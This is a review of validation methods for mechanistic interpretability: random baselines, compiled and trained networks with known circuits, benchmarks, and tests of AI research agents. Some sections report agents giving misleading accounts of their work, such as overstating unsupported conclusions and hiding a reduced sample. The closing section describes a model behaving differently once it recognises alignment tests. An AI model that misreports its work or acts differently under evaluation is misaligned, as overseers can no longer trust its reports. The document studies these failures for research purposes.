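Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers judge sparse autoencoders by indirect scores. One score measures how accurately the autoencoder reconstructs the model's activations. Another is auto-interpretability, in which a language model describes a feature from texts that activate it, then uses the description to predict where else the feature is active.

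In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) computed these scores for Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and for three random versions of each. The first version had the weights from before training. The second had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and the third was like the second but kept the trained embeddings. As a further control, they ran the trained model with fresh random noise in place of every token's embedding.

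In the largest model, auto-interpretability scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. Reconstruction scores were also broadly similar for trained and random models. The gap in auto-interpretability scores was wider in the smallest model. This fits an earlier finding by Trenton Bricken and colleagues that the score separated trained from random one-layer transformers.

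Measuring how many different tokens activate each feature worked better. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, whereas in random models they mostly still responded to only one or a few. For example, one feature in the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model responded to the word "trainers". The noise control also produced features that responded to many tokens, but their descriptions were poor. Only the trained model had features that both responded to many tokens and had accurate descriptions.

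A random network still produces similar activations each time the word "trainers" appears, and a sparse autoencoder may capture this correctly. It would be a mistake to treat the resulting feature as evidence of something the network had learned. Heap and colleagues don't claim that sparse autoencoders learn nothing from trained models.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that the reproducibility of features across random seeds also distinguishes a trained GPT-2 from a random one. Sparse autoencoders got high auto-interpretability scores on both models, but the random model's features did not recur when the sparse autoencoder was given a different seed.

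Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, instead kept the language model trained and randomised part of the sparse autoencoder. When all its directions were fixed at random, the best feature for a concept still predicted that concept with 70 percent accuracy, the same as in a fully trained sparse autoencoder. With tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance. The randomised autoencoder did do worse on two other measures. It explained 58 percent of the variance, compared with 85 percent for the trained one, and its score for editing facts through the features was about 0.6, compared with about 0.73.

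The paper's broader claim, that random baselines match trained sparse autoencoders on all the standard scores, relies mainly on a looser baseline whose directions could turn by up to 37 degrees from their random starting points. This baseline explained 79% of the variance and scored 0.88 for auto-interpretability, compared with 0.90 after full training. A random direction in a space of 2,304 dimensions starts almost at right angles to any given concept, but turning it by 37 degrees can raise its cosine similarity to that concept from about 0 to 0.6. Training can therefore still align these directions substantially with concepts, so the baseline with fully fixed directions is the better negative control.

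Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 known features. Three of the four sparse autoencoder designs they tested recovered only 7 to 9 percent of those features while explaining about 71 percent of the variance. The fourth recovered 43 percent. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a sparse autoencoder has found the right features.

Some methods do pass a test on random networks. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for 175 features in single activation dimensions and small groups of them. With random weights, no features passed the detection threshold in Qwen 3.5-4B or Gemma 3-4B, but 11 did in Mistral 7B. The test used only one random seed, but it gives a rough false-detection rate of 6 percent for Mistral to compare with the trained model's results.

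### Which negative control catches which error

| Control | Error it catches | Error it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained weights | Crediting training with a result that comes from the architecture, the tokens or the method | Misdescribing something that the network did learn |
| Shuffled labels | Using a map or classifier that can memorise arbitrary answers | Finding information that the network carries but doesn't use |
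| Random directions of equal size | Mistaking the effect of any similar disturbance, or the luck of a large dictionary, for a specific finding | Accepting a misleading direction that an optimiser selected |
| Random circuits of equal size | Crediting the choice of components with a result that depends only on their number | Accepting a circuit that works through a normally inactive pathway |

Researchers who test a method on a randomised network should report how they randomised it. Heap and colleagues found that models with weights redrawn at the original scale resembled the trained models more closely than models from before training did, so the redrawn models were the harder test. Randomising only the layer under study, as Makelov and colleagues did, can show whether an effect depends on what that layer has learned.

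An untrained model gives a baseline, but it doesn't show how much scores vary by chance. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), which compares language models with brain recordings, makes this distinction. Its untrained models show whether training adds anything beyond the architecture, the tokeniser and the fitted readout. Repeatedly shuffling the labels would instead show how high a score can be when there is no real relationship.

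**Shuffled labels.** For IOI, a researcher could give each pair of names a random label and train the map again. The label for each pair has to stay fixed. If it were redrawn for every prompt, no method could predict the labels on new prompts, and even a map that memorises names would appear to pass. Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers met the same problem with probes, which are classifiers trained to read information from activations. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks with arbitrary labels for probes.

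Testing thousands of features against real labels also produces some matches by luck. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) addresses this with knockoffs, artificial copies of the features that have similar correlations with each other but no extra information about the labels. The method selects a feature only if it clearly outperforms its copy. It selected 129 features while limiting the expected share of false ones to 10 percent.

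A random direction used as a control should change the activations by the same amount as the direction under test. A random circuit should have the same number of edges as the circuit under test, as in Mahale's comparison of IOI circuits. It also helps to match the layers and keep a connected path from input to output. Otherwise, the random circuit may fail only because no information can get through it.

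If the original result came from a search, the control needs the same search. A random direction in the layer-8 MLP would probably have little effect on IOI, so comparing against it would make the direction DAS found look genuine. Comparing that direction with the best one DAS could find in a random layer exposed the problem.

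## Networks built with a known answer, and AI agents that repeat published analyses

When a new method disagrees with the published IOI circuit, either the method or the circuit could be wrong. Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by building a network that uses a mechanism they chose in advance. They then know which components a sound method should find, and the remaining components serve as negative controls.

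### Compiling a program into a transformer

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights without training. The programs are written in RASP, a language Weiss and colleagues designed in 2021 to describe what transformers compute. RASP has two kinds of instruction. An elementwise operation changes the value at each position separately, as an MLP layer does. A select-aggregate operation chooses which positions to read from and averages the values there, as an attention head does.

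The table traces a three-line program on the input x, a, c, x. At each position, the program computes the share of tokens so far that are "x".

| Line of the program | Result at the four positions | Part of the network |
|---|---|---|
| is_x = (tokens == "x") | 1, 0, 0, 1 | MLP in the first layer |
| prevs = select(indices, indices, <=) | Each position selects itself and all earlier ones | Attention pattern of a head in the second layer |
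| frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x) | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 | Output of the same head |

At the third position, for example, the head averages 1, 0 and 0 to get 1/3. The compiler produces this network in six steps:

1. Turn the program into a graph with one node per operation.
2. List the values that each variable can take. The list is finite because the vocabulary and the input length are fixed.
3. Translate each node separately, elementwise operations into MLPs and select-aggregate operations into attention heads.
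4. Assign these parts to layers, so that each part comes after the ones it depends on.
5. Give every variable its own directions in the residual stream and stack the layers.
6. Write everything out as ordinary weight matrices.

The resulting transformer carries 14 numbers at each position. Twelve describe the input, one holds is_x and one holds the answer. The first attention layer and the second MLP do nothing, and exist only because a transformer alternates attention and MLP layers.

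The answer for a compiled network is known exactly, unlike the answer for IOI. But the network is very unlike a trained one. Most of its weights are zero, and a plot of the residual stream shows each variable separately. RASP also can't express a computation that makes some next tokens more likely and others less likely, as the name movers in GPT-2 do. Lindner and colleagues therefore call success on compiled models "a minimum bar rather than a full validation".

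They tried to make the networks more realistic by training a projection that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The program above still worked with 6 dimensions instead of 14. A compressed sorting program was also almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs had a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the original. It apparently encoded where each token should go in a different way. So even limited training can change the mechanism while leaving the outputs correct, and the researcher then no longer knows the true mechanism.

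### Training a network to follow a circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, dealt with this by checking the mechanism throughout training. Their collection has 86 small transformers, 85 based on RASP programs and one on a simplified IOI circuit. Before training each network, they decided which component should carry each variable of the program. The remaining components should not influence the answer.

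Training then combines three penalties. Suppose the program is the one above, the first input is x, a, c, x, and the second is a, a, a, a:

- **Interchange loss.** Copy is_x from the second input into the first, in both the program and the network. The program now gives 0 at every position, and the loss penalises the network for giving anything else.
- **Strictness loss.** Copy the output of a component outside the circuit instead. The network should still give 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.
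- **Behaviour loss.** Run the network without any intervention and compare its answer with the correct one.

total loss = interchange loss + w × strictness loss + behaviour loss

The weight w was between 0.4 and 10, depending on the task. Gupta and colleagues found that an earlier training method, which had no strictness loss, often left components outside the circuit with a large effect on the output. Such a network passes every test of the intended components even though other components compute part of the output. Gupta and colleagues trained their 16 main networks until both kinds of intervention gave the right result on every validation example.

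The strictness loss lets an outside component contribute a constant, because replacing that constant with its value from another input changes nothing. Under zero ablation, some components outside the circuit do affect the answer. Gupta and colleagues concede that their circuits may not be entirely true, but note that many researchers distrust zero ablation. The known answer is therefore reliable for ablation with values from other inputs, as in training, and for mean ablation, which they checked separately.

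The weights of these networks are distributed much like those of normally trained ones. Edge attribution patching still did badly on the 16 main networks. Gupta and colleagues found that the gradients it relies on were very small there, possibly because they had trained the networks to perfection. They describe the collection as a worst-case test, meaning that a method that fails on it won't work on large models. That doesn't follow if the method fails because of how they built the networks.

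The simplified IOI network has six layers of four heads. Its circuit has three steps, each in its own layer: detecting the repeated name, inhibiting it and copying the other name. It lacks the backup and negative heads that make IOI in GPT-2 hard to analyze, so a method can recover this circuit perfectly and still give wrong results when a network self-repairs.

| Test case | Source of the known answer | Main gain | Main loss |
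|---|---|---|---|
| IOI in GPT-2 small | Analysis of a trained model | A real language model, with redundancy | The answer is incomplete and depends on the ablation |
| Tracr | A program compiled into weights | The answer is exact | Unnaturally tidy weights and variables |
| InterpBench | Training that enforces a circuit | A known circuit with more natural weights | Tiny networks with one task each, and weak gradients |

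### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), includes both kinds of test. It uses four language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B, and an InterpBench network trained on IOI. Mueller and colleagues chose two of the four tasks, IOI and two-digit arithmetic, because researchers had studied them heavily, and the other two, simple multiple-choice questions and the ARC science questions, because researchers had not.

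The first track tests methods for finding circuits. Each method ranks the model's edges, and the benchmark builds circuits of ten sizes from the ranking, from 0.1 percent of the edges to all of them. For each circuit it computes:

faithfulness = (circuit − empty circuit) / (full model − empty circuit)

Each term is a logit difference, and the empty circuit is the model with everything ablated. Two scores summarise the ten results. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of faithfulness against size, so higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1, so 0 is best. A circuit with a faithfulness of 1.2 raises the CPR but counts as an error of 0.2 in the CMD.

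A method whose circuits recovered nothing at any size short of the full model would get a CMD of 0.75, the same as random rankings get on IOI in GPT-2. The score gives little weight to small circuits because it measures size on a linear scale, so circuits with under a tenth of the edges determine only about a tenth of the area.

For the built network, the benchmark can check the edges themselves. It reports the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true edge ranks above a randomly chosen other edge. The table shows some of the results at release:

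| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small (CMD, lower is better) | IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B (CMD, lower is better) | IOI, built network (AUROC, higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Patching every edge in turn | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching, values from other prompts | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| Attribution patching, mean values | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| Integrated gradients on inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
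| Integrated gradients on activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Learned mask over edges | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.74 |

Integrated gradients improve on attribution patching by repeating its estimate at several points between two inputs. Mueller and colleagues rated the version applied to inputs best overall across tasks and models.

On GPT-2, five methods score 0.02 or 0.03, so the most famous test case no longer separates the good methods. Patching every edge in turn is the best of the five on GPT-2, but it does worse than a random ranking on the built network. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. They ran the method on fewer examples because it is so slow, and it measures each edge alone, which may not predict the effect of removing many edges at once. A random ranking should average 0.5, so the 0.44 from three random seeds indicates how much chance affects results on a single small network.

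The choice of replacement value makes a big difference on GPT-2, where attribution patching scores 0.03 with values from other prompts and 0.29 with means. The benchmark also evaluates circuits with values from other prompts, which favors the first version. On the built network, where the true edges are known, the mean version does slightly better.

The second track tests whether a method can find where a model stores a particular variable. In an addition problem, the variable might be the carried 1. The sum 17 + 25 has a carry and 30 + 47 doesn't, so copying the carry variable's value from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. A method scores well if patching the features it picked has that effect. DAS did best, and features from sparse autoencoders were no better than the raw dimensions of the activations. However, DAS trains its directions to maximise this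 score, and the earlier result on the layer-8 MLP shows that it can find misleading directions. Its lead is therefore good evidence that those directions control the output, but weaker evidence about what the model normally does.

Two public leaderboards accept new methods and score them on private test data, so the ranking at release is a baseline and may no longer be current. For IOI, the private data use names and objects that don't appear in the public sets.

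### An agent and six published circuits

AI agents can now run such experiments themselves, and the obvious way to test them is to have them repeat a published analysis. Tal Haklay and colleagues did this in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, using six circuits from the literature:

| Task | Model | Components |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 18 heads |
| IOI | Pythia-160M | 14 heads |
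| Completing a year later than a given one | GPT-2 small | 8 heads, 4 MLPs |
| Three-letter acronyms | GPT-2 small | 8 heads |
| Colours of objects | GPT-2 medium | 27 heads |
| Contents of boxes | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads |

The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, received the list of components in the circuits, so it only had to explain what each one does, not find them. For each component, it inspected attention patterns, converted outputs to logits, patched activations and revised its hypotheses, using an average of 14.2 tool calls. Claude then grouped components with similar roles. A second model, GPT-5, judged which published description each explanation matched.

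As a baseline, Haklay and colleagues gave Claude a fixed set of results from the same tools and asked for an explanation in a single pass. Both the agent and the baseline agreed fairly well with the published accounts but didn't consistently match them. The agent did about as well as the baseline, so designing its own experiments gave it no consistent advantage on this measure. *Automating interpretability with agents*, a forum post about explaining the features of sparse autoencoders, likewise reports that an agent only equalled the scores of a fixed pipeline. Human experts scored worse than both, which raises doubts about what those scores measure.

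Some disagreements with the published answers may not be the agent's fault. An earlier analysis had labelled head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 examples of general text, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42 percent of cases. The label came from IOI prompts and may be right for those, but it is too simple as a general description. In LLaMA-7B, the published analysis describes 40 heads as fetching the contents of the right box, so an agent would lose marks for correctly saying that head 14.13, one of the 40, does something else. That head attended most to the right object in 2 percent of 500 examples, compared with 90 percent for head 15.5.

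They also tried a score that doesn't require a published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. They used the effects of these swaps to compute a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when heads in the same group are more alike than heads in different groups. For IOI in GPT-2, the published groups scored 0.21, the agent's averaged 0.03, the baseline's −0.08 and random groups −0.28. The published groups for the colours task scored only 0.02, so either those heads don't fall into clear groups or the swap test can't detect the groups.

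### Answers from memory

When Claude recited the IOI circuit from memory, it correctly named the published name movers, S-inhibition heads, previous-token heads and induction heads. It also named the published duplicate-token heads, but wrongly added two others to that class. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit. During the analysis, Claude never mentioned recognising the task, and most of its explanations did not use the original paper's terms, so a reader of the transcripts could easily have missed that Claude might have been recalling the published answer.

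To find out how much the agent relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues corrupted its experimental results:

result shown = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

Accuracy fell substantially once α exceeded 0.7. The noise would have made no difference if the agent had ignored its experiments, so it can't have relied on memory alone. Below 0.7, accuracy changed little, which could mean that Claude remembered the answer or that it could still detect the pattern through the noise.

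An agent can also guess the answer. Claude said it did not recognise the task about boxes, but from one example prompt it described an algorithm much like the published one. Most published circuits involve a few familiar kinds of attention head, so a plausible guess has a good chance of being right.

Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, tested a research agent partly by having it reproduce 16 existing papers. They report that it ran experiments more reliably than both Claude Code (Anthropic's general coding agent) and an earlier automated scientist. The agent draws on a database of 13,000 studies of AI mechanisms. Reproducing papers reasonably tests whether an agent can carry out experiments but, as with earlier systems, a matching conclusion is weak evidence that the agent could have reached it alone.

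### Checking thirty research outputs

In *The Story is Not the Science*, Xiaoyan Bai and colleagues examined both the experiments and the conclusions of 30 research outputs: ten replications by an AI agent, ten open-ended projects by an agent, and ten code repositories from human researchers. Another agent, built on Claude Code, reran the code and filled in a checklist. Over 90 percent of the outputs had at least one reproducibility failure, such as code that didn't run or results that changed. In 80 percent, there were inconsistencies between the claims, the plan and the evidence.

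These percentages partly reflect a strict rule, under which an item passed only if it passed in all three runs of the checker. Suppose a faultless project was checked on ten items, and each item had a 5 percent chance of failing by mistake in each run. If the mistakes were independent, 79 percent of such projects would fail at least one item. Some failures were also minor, such as missing significance tests or errors that the agent fixed a few steps later.

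Human experts using the same checklist found many of the same problems, so the problems were not just an artefact of the checker. The experts found 87 issues, and the checker caught 67 of these and raised 51 others. The checker's agreement with the experts fell from above 80 percent to about 45 percent when it could read only the reports or could not run the code.

The agent's replication of IOI shows why the code matters. The agent concluded in its report that the evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis, but its circuit retained −4.2 percent of the model's logit difference, meaning that the circuit on average gave the wrong name a slightly higher logit than the correct one. The published circuit retains 87 percent. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent remembered the expected conclusion. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes another failure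 on an IOI-style problem, in which the agent's "validation" only checked whether a component was in the agent's own list.

Agents also made errors on less famous tasks. In a replication of the acronym study, the agent reported a correlation of 0.66, but the checker got 0.72. The agent had used only the first 20 examples and did not disclose this. In an open-ended project on unanswerable questions, removing the circuit the agent identified did only 0.73 times as much damage as removing random components, but the agent claimed in its report that the circuit was important.

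### Using answers that the agent can't know

The IOI circuit is well known, so an AI agent being tested on it could look up the answer. The private test data in *MIB* don't prevent this, because changing the names in the prompts leaves the circuit the same. The problem doesn't arise when a human tests a new patching script, since the script can't look anything up.

Testing an agent on an unpublished result, or on a mechanism the tester has just built, avoids the problem. InterpBench also helps by assigning each head of the program to a randomly chosen head in the same layer, so an agent that knows the program still has to find where each part is. But the existing networks and their answers are public, and later models may have seen them in training. Each network usually took between one and eight hours to train on a single graphics card, so a careful tester can make new ones.

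Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, scored agents on 84 InterpBench networks with 163 components. They left out IOI because the agents might have memorised it. They used the RASP program to record each component's role as a short description and one of five labels. An agent received the list of components and some example inputs and outputs, and had to give each component's label and description and explain the whole task.

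Their own agent, HyVE, works in a loop. In the network that computes the share of "x" tokens, one version observed that the first MLP's output was a different size for "x" than for other tokens. It guessed that the MLP detects "x", and planned to test this by swapping the MLP's output between the two kinds of token. If a test refutes the guess, HyVE tries again, with at most three guesses per component. Khan and colleagues ran it with four language models:

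| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3 Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Task identified | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without error | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The label scores are less impressive than they look because 72 of the 163 components have the same label, so always choosing that label would score 44 percent. The descriptions are a harder test, and even the best models averaged little more than half the available marks.

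Most problems arose after the models had formed a hypothesis. On a sample of 17 components, human raters found that the hypotheses of the three strongest models nearly always followed from their observations. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, averaging 1.71 out of 2, but nearly half of its code failed. Claude's code almost always ran, but its tests averaged only 1.24. Skipping the tests lowered the share of tasks identified from 83 to 69 percent with Gemini, but only from 63 to 60 percent with GPT-5.4.

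An agent can't recall a published circuit for a network built with a known answer, but it can still guess. Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code without HyVE's fixed procedure. It identified the task as often as HyVE did, about 77 percent of the time, but it ran a causal test in only 15 cases. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in the other 4 it worked out the task from the examples without loading the network. A tester therefore has to inspect the experiments as well as score the answer, or set a task where the examples don't reveal the mechanism.

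Khan and colleagues also tested HyVE on ten components that Llama-3-8B, a naturally trained model, uses or appears to use to add three numbers. They worked out the reference answers with their own interventions and included some components that look important but have little causal effect. Claude described eight components correctly and two partly. GPT-5.4 got six right, three partly right and one wrong. Gemini, which had identified the most tasks on the built networks, got one right, two partly right and seven wrong, often because it treated a component whose output matched the answer as a cause of the answer. Ten components are too few to rank the models, but Gemini's result shows that a good score on built networks doesn't guarantee one on a naturally trained model.

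## Whether success on small problems carries over to new ones

A method that recovers the indirect object identification circuit in GPT-2 small can still fail on a newer model. The newer model may do the task differently, or the method may have worked on GPT-2 small only because researchers tuned it on that model.

One reason to expect some transfer is that the same kinds of attention head recur across models and tasks. Induction heads occur in models of many sizes and help with several tasks, including IOI. Findings from small models can also be useful elsewhere. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, credits the discovery of induction heads with improving state space models, an alternative to transformers.

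### Circuits that persist as models train and grow

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed IOI and three other simple tasks through the training of the Pythia models, which have 154 public checkpoints each. They searched for circuits in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Each circuit was the smallest they could find that kept at least 80 percent of the model's performance.

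Individual attention heads changed function during training. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and stopped at about 30 billion. Tigges and colleagues classed it as an induction head in the fully trained model, where other heads copied the names. The model's performance on indirect object identification stayed steady.

To find out whether the algorithm had changed too, they worked out the IOI circuit of the fully trained Pythia-160M and split it into three steps. For each step they computed:

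share = effect of ablating the heads in that step / effect of ablating everything that could feed the same receiver

The shares stayed stable once the circuit had formed and were also high in the larger models. They were generally above 50 percent, and above 70 percent for the heads that write the answer. This is good evidence that the main steps persist, although a share of 50 percent means half of the effect comes from other components.

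Some details did change between models. The larger models used duplicate-token heads but Pythia-160M did not, and larger models tended to have larger circuits. Copy suppression heads lower the correct name's logit in GPT-2 small, but in Pythia they mostly lower the incorrect name's logit, which helps the model. A researcher who assumed that these heads always do harm would get the sign of their effect in Pythia wrong. Tigges and colleagues caution that they studied one model family, on tasks easy enough for small models.

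### Other model families and other prompts

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) introduces a score for whether two models use the same algorithm. They make variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit, then compare the internal values. The score is 0 if a model always resembles its own variants more than it resembles the other model, and 1 if the two models can't be told apart this way.

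The similarity score was calibrated on 600 networks built from six hand-written algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 once. Pairs of networks that sorted the list averaged 0.43, while pairs of one sorting network and one counting network averaged 0.01. On indirect object identification, the average was 0.73 for pairs of Pythia models, 0.92 for pairs of GPT-2 models and 0.13 for pairs with one model from each family.

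This supports transfer across sizes but not from GPT-2 to Pythia. However, models in one family also share training data, which could make their internal values similar even if they use different algorithms. Sun and Toneva took the circuits from earlier studies, including one by Tigges and colleagues, so their study is not a fully independent check.

The size of a normal effect may transfer even less well. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, counted how many heads had to be ablated, starting with the most important, to do 80 percent damage:

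| Model | Intact logit difference on IOI | Heads ablated, IOI | Heads ablated, induction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.29 | 5 | More than 20 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.41 | 2 | 22 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.55 | 3 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.39 | 1 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.37 | 1 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.79 | 1 | 6 |

In Qwen2.5, as in many current models, groups of attention heads share their keys and values. Venkatesh thinks this sharing concentrates circuits in a few heads, but concedes that the two model families also differ in training.

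A single head probably does not perform IOI in Qwen2.5. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, six heads share each set of values, so ablating one set disrupts all six. The critical head in the two larger models is in the first layer, and ablating that layer's attention also destroyed their recall of facts, so the damage may not be specific to IOI. Venkatesh's control was a random head from a middle layer, but another first-layer head would have been a better comparison. *Test, then Route* (2026) reports that the strongest name-copying head in Gemma-3-4B, where heads also share keys and values, recovered only 27 percent of the effect.

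Researchers can use known answers to find problems in such comparisons. Venkatesh found no working induction heads in Pythia-160M, but Tigges and colleagues had identified three in the model's circuit for indirect object identification. The model's loss on Venkatesh's repeated sequences was 7.7 higher than random guessing would give, which suggests a problem with the sequences.

*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) moved to larger models because GPT-2 small preferred the right name on only 57 percent of prompts, compared with the 99.3 percent that Wang and colleagues had measured. The prompts or the code must differ considerably, and it would be worth finding out how before comparing circuits between models.

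Circuits may not even transfer between versions of a task in the same model. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared the highest-ranked edges for different versions of the same tasks and found average overlaps of 0.30 to 0.66. On one task version in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit found on that version was 93 percent faithful, while a circuit found on another version was 39 percent faithful. Still, in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026), scores from a smaller model often helped to recover faithful circuits in a larger one, across two model families and six tasks.

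### A newer method on an older problem

The interpretability company Goodfire tried the cross-layer transcoder, a method introduced by Anthropic researchers, on a known problem. A cross-layer transcoder is a sparse dictionary of features trained to approximate the outputs of a model's MLP layers. Each feature takes the input to one MLP and contributes to the output of that layer and all later ones, so researchers can trace how features affect each other and the model's answer.

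Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* uses the task of completing "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Michael Hanna and colleagues studied this task in GPT-2 small in 2023 and found MLP neurons that raise the logits of years after the starting year and lower those of earlier years. Because the task relies heavily on MLPs, it suits transcoders better than IOI does.

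Goodfire trained a transcoder with 589,824 features and used the 1711 prompt to select the most influential ones. It then varied the starting year and measured how each feature affected the logits of possible end years. Some of the features were:

| Feature | End years it favours | Starting years for which it has an effect |
|---|---|---|
| 425104 | Above 12, especially above 60 | Nearly all |
| 461858 | About 10 to 30 | 6 to 14 |
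| 349410 | Around 11 | Only 11 |
| 402486 | Low years | Below 27 |
| 399423 | Even years | Odd years |

Several features favour later years, as one would expect from the original account. But feature 425104 largely ignores the starting year, so it would favour 62 even after 90. Feature 402486 favours low years, which often gives the wrong answer. The feature for even years also responds to text such as "pros and", where an opposite comes next, and nothing in the original account clearly corresponds to it.

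These differences could mean that Hanna and colleagues missed part of the mechanism. However, they combined results from many prompts, while Goodfire selected its features from one, which probably explains why some features work only for years near 11. The transcoder may also split up the computation in a way that GPT-2 does not. Goodfire measured each feature's contribution to the logits but did not remove any features to see whether the answers changed. Ablating the even-year direction in GPT-2 itself, over many starting years, would help show whether the model uses it.

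### The objection to hand-picked tasks

A person can write a short program for greater-than, indirect object identification or modular addition. Stephen Casper argued in 2023 that this gives researchers an unrealistic advantage, because they can easily guess the mechanism before they look for it. But people use neural networks for problems that nobody knows how to program, and Casper expects the failures that matter in advanced systems to have less obvious causes.

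Casper also objected that papers seldom explain how their authors chose the task. If researchers try several tasks and publish the one with the cleanest circuit, the published successes overstate how well the method works. Casper still praised the ablation tests in the IOI paper and the thoroughness of the modular addition work.

Casper proposed testing methods on useful tasks, such as finding a planted fault. Casper and colleagues gave people the output of nine methods and asked them to identify 12 planted triggers in an image classifier from multiple-choice options. Even with the better methods, people chose correctly less than half the time on average.

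Potts defends the field against most of its critics but wants researchers to analyse problems that matter, not only toy problems that show off their methods. One of Potts's examples is the excessive flattery of OpenAI's GPT-4o in 2025. As far as the public knows, developers found the problem by observing the model's behaviour, then fixed it through training and a new system prompt, without analysing any circuit.

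These criticisms apply less to calibration than to research on small tasks for their own sake, because a calibration problem needs an answer simple enough for researchers to know. But a method will probably make more mistakes on messier mechanisms, so its error rate on IOI is best treated as a minimum for those cases.

### What proxy tasks showed about sparse autoencoders

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main aim. It would instead measure progress with proxy tasks, which stand in for goals that nobody can measure directly. For instance, researchers can try to stop a current model from behaving differently when it recognises a test, as a proxy for doing the same with a future model, which they can't yet try.

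The team based much of its argument on its own research into sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. It had judged the autoencoders by how well they reconstructed activations with a given number of active features. Reconstruction scores improved, but the team could not say what the remaining error meant or how low it needed to be. After six months, it had learned little about whether sparse autoencoders could make any activation interpretable. A later test by Korznikov and colleagues on artificial activations suggests the same weakness in reconstruction scores.

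Results on proxy tasks were clearer. The team had predicted that a classifier built from a few sparse autoencoder features would outperform an ordinary probe on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, also found that adding sparse autoencoders to simpler classifiers did not consistently improve them. But sparse autoencoders did help researchers find things they had not known to look for, such as a hidden goal. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (2025) likewise recommends them for discovering unknown concepts, not for acting on known ones.

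The team's main example of useful work came from Anthropic. In 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misbehaviour in the company's existing alignment tests, partly because it recognised them as tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from the model's activations, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8 percent. They derived the direction from one pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

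### Objections to proxy tasks

A method can do well on a proxy task without bringing the real goal any closer. The DeepMind team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit statements such as "I should lie now". It also points out a flaw in an exercise where researchers had to discover a goal that others had trained into a model. The data available to them included some obviously suspicious training documents, so a good text search could partly replace an understanding of the model. The team recommends regularly looking for such gaps between the proxy and the goal, but this can only find gaps that someone thinks of.

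Another concern is that researchers will pursue the metric at the expense of understanding. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a blog post by yogesh, argues that improving a safety metric and learning how a model works are separate achievements. If funding and attention follow the metric, researchers will drop work that explains a model but loses to a simple baseline. The post's example is a system from Anthropic that translates activations into text. Anthropic acknowledges that the text may describe something the activations do not contain.

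In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defends the aim of full understanding. Gao argues that this work has measurable goals, because existing explanations score zero on the strictest tests of faithfulness. Gao's team trained models with sparse connections and used around six neurons and attention channels to explain behaviours about as complex as IOI, whereas the IOI circuit has 26 heads of 64 channels each. However, Gao's team trained new models to be easy to interpret, while Wang and colleagues had to explain an existing one. One reader replied that self-repair and negative heads, which both occur in the IOI circuit, make full explanations hard in practice.

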